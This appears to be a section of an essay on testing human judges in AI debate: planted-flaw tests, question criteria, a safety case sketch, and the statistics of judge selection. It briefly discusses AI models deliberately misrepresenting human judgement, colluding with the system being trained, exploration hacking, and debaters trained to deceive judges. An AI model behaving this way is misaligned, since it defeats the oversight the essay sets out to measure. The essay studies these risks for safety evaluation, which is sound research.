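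For the planted flaw, experimenters insert a mistake into an otherwise sound argument and ask judges to find it. A debater might say that the 59-megajoule record proves the reactor produced more energy than it used. The record concerns only the energy released, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Some judges should see the argument without the flaw, because a suspicious judge who objects to everything will find every flaw. Psychologists separate real sensitivity from suspicion with

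*d*′ = *z*(share of flawed arguments the judge objects to) − *z*(share of sound arguments the judge objects to)

where *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A judge who objects to 70% of flawed arguments and 10% of sound ones has a *d*′ of about 1.8. One who objects to 70% and 40% has only 0.8, despite catching just as many flaws.

IBM used a very crude form of this test. To check that its raters were paying attention, it gave some of them a Project Debater speech written for a different motion, and these debates scored significantly lower. Kirchner and colleagues came closer by using a sneaky prover whose solutions contained subtle mistakes, but people only had to say whether a solution was correct. A judge who rejects a wrong solution for the wrong reason would pass that test but fail one that asked where the mistake was.

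### What makes a good test question

All these measures depend on the questions. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists nine criteria for choosing them, the last two of which are desirable rather than essential:

1. The experimenters know the true answer.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge doesn't already know which is true.
3. The debaters know more than the judge.
4. A complete proof of the answer would be too long for the debate.
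5. The judge can check some of the facts.
6. Nothing about a debater's manner gives away who is lying.
7. There are enough questions, debaters and judges for reliable statistics.
8. Some questions trigger a known bias.
9. The questions resemble real work in fields such as science, mathematics or ethics.

Few tasks meet all the criteria. Irving and Askell considered debates about gambles, such as whether to take $2 for certain or a 40% chance of $1 and a 60% chance of $3. Psychologists know a lot about people's biases in such choices, but a debater can calculate that the gamble is worth $2.20 on average, so the question may fail the fourth criterion.

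The game with the hidden photograph meets most of the criteria, since there are endless photographs and each one contains too many pixels to discuss. It fails the sixth when the debaters are people. A judge can ask each debater to spend 15 seconds naming as many details as possible, which is easier for the honest one, who only has to describe the picture. This trick would probably not work on an AI system that can invent details as fast as it can report them, so an experiment that allowed it would make debate look safer than it is.

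Carro and colleagues had to balance similar demands, because they wanted topics with verifiable answers on which ordinary people would still have some opinion. People hold their strongest opinions on political questions, which often have no agreed answer. The researchers' choice of little-known technologies met the second criterion, since judges did no better than chance beforehand. It didn't meet the fifth, since the judges could check almost nothing.

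The first criterion can fail without anyone noticing. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements from reliable sources but had no experts verify them. One of their true claims is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. Mistakes in the answer key make good judges look less accurate, and a judge who notices a mistake might be marked wrong for it. If 5% of the "correct" answers are wrong, a judge who is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 86% of the time.

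### When nobody has the answer

Developers cannot measure accuracy on the questions where they most need debate. Irving and Askell suggest starting with verifiable questions and moving gradually to harder, more value-laden ones.

For intermediate cases, experimenters can use an approximate answer, such as one that two experts agree on for an unsettled question in their field, as the debaters did about quantum computers. But this standard misses any mistakes that the experts and the judge share, as do the larger expert teams suggested for estimating human error.

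An absolute score, such as "judges are right 85% of the time", may not hold for a more capable debater or a harder subject. Irving and Askell think a finding that one format is reliably better than another is more likely to hold. Developers can use such a finding to choose a format, but not to determine whether the better format is good enough.

They also note that the system doesn't have to answer every question. If tests show that people judge one type of question badly, developers can train the system to admit uncertainty on questions of that type. Separate results for each type of question are more useful for this than one overall score, even a high one.

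### What a safety case would need from people

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute concerns an AI agent that does AI research for its developer in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developer uses debate to train the agent to be honest. Buhl and colleagues assume that the judges are reliable, which they call "good human input". This assumption covers both people's judgements and those of a model that simulates them.

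The assumption enters the argument through an imaginary process called *M*, in which someone writes out every possible argument and counterargument and a person judges the end of every line of argument. No one could run *M* in practice, but the sketch treats it as the standard that debate should match. The developer has to show that the trained system gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and that *M*'s answers are mostly true. If people judge badly, *M* will give wrong answers, and so will a debate that imitates it perfectly.

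Buhl and colleagues split the assumption into two parts. People's systematic errors must stay within some limit, and so must the errors of the model that simulates people in training. If people are systematically wrong on at most 3% of the relevant questions, and the model differs from their judgement on at most another 2%, the training signal is systematically wrong on at most 5%.

The sketch proposes trial debates to test the human judges. In fields such as mathematics, developers can compare people's judgements with the correct answers. Elsewhere, they can at least check whether the judgements look reasonable and whether known biases affect them. The sketch also lists problems that could undermine this evidence: accuracy in mathematics may not carry over to other fields, people may have biases nobody has thought to test for, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be.

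Average accuracy would be poor evidence here because it does not separate random errors from systematic ones. Judges who are right 90% of the time may be making scattered mistakes, or they may all be getting the same tenth of the questions wrong. The trials therefore need several judges for every question and a count of the questions that most judges got wrong.

Trials also need many questions. If most judges are right on each of 300 randomly chosen questions, the developer can be 95% confident that the typical judge is wrong on no more than about 1% of such questions. With 30 questions, the limit is about 10%. Neither figure applies if trained debaters lead judges to different questions, so the trial questions should come from the ends of real debates between trained systems.

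Developers who use a model to simulate human judges need evidence that the simulation is accurate. Buhl and colleagues worry mainly that the model could deliberately misrepresent human judgement, possibly in collusion with the system in training. The simulator doesn't have to be superhuman, so they suggest using a model that tests show to be incapable of such deception. That model could still predict people badly by accident, so developers would also have to compare its verdicts with those of real people on new debates.

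The sketch describes good human input as likely to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish. It covers only questions about AI research and excludes value judgements, partly because research questions should involve fewer moral and emotional biases, though mistakes in reasoning would remain.

### Choosing judges and setting limits

The results of an evaluation may not hold for people unlike its participants. Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507, dropping those who failed an attention check or finished suspiciously fast, and removing some others to balance the groups. These exclusions are reasonable in research, but they mean the results apply to attentive judges. A developer who plans to collect verdicts from hurried workers should test the AI with such workers. Irving and Askell thought that alignment might require thousands or tens of thousands of people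 and millions of short interactions, so a result from a handful of excellent judges may not be usable.

Developers can select good judges, as Khan and colleagues did, but they need to retest those judges on new questions. Suppose 100 people each judge ten debates, and each person has a 60% chance of judging any debate correctly. By luck alone, about 17 of them will get at least eight right. A developer who hires those 17 and reports their scores will claim over 80% accuracy, but the same judges will average about 60% on the next set of debates. Irving and Askell also warn that selection can introduce bias, for example if the test favours people who share the experimenters' opinions.

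Time and length limits affect what the test measures. In their debate about quantum computers, Irving and Askell capped the transcript at 3,000 words and aimed for no more than 15 to 20 minutes of judging. At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a transcript of that length takes about 12.5 minutes to read, which leaves 2.5 to 7.5 minutes for thinking. Carro and colleagues' debates had at most 600 words, which take about 2.5 minutes to read.

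Neither limit is right for every question. A tight limit keeps debaters from winning by volume, as in the training experiments, but may cut off the explanation an honest debater needs. Experimenters can find out which problem they have by giving different judges 5, 15 or 45 minutes with the same debate, and by having the debaters argue the same question at several lengths. If accuracy rises with the time allowed, the judges could understand the arguments but needed more time. If it stays low even at 45 minutes, more time won't help, and the problem is the argument, the evidence or the judges.

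### Debaters that are trying to win

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, not the worst ones a determined debater could find, because their debaters defended fixed, assigned statements. Irving and Askell describe the experiment developers need as one optimisation inside another. The experimenters first make the debaters as good as possible at winning before a given kind of judge, then measure how well the judge does. If they change the task or the judges, they may have to train the debaters again.

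If a model is worse at defending false answers than true ones, the debaters are not equally skilled even when the same model argues both sides. The honest side then wins more often for a reason unrelated to the judge, and this advantage may disappear with further training.

Buhl and colleagues suggest a test for exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a successful strategy so that training won't reinforce it. They would hold one debater fixed and keep training its opponent, to see whether the fixed debater's reward falls significantly. Experimenters could adapt this to test human judges by holding the honest debater fixed and training the dishonest one on people's verdicts, or on a model's predictions of them, bringing in new judges at regular intervals.

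If the honest debater's win rate starts at 80% and stays near there after several rounds of such training, that is much better evidence than the first 80% alone. If it falls to 60%, the experimenters should let the honest debater train in response. A recovery would suggest that the lies had answers people could understand. If the win rate stays at 60%, either the judges cannot follow the honest reply or the honest debater has not found one, and the tests with restated points and planted flaws can help tell which.
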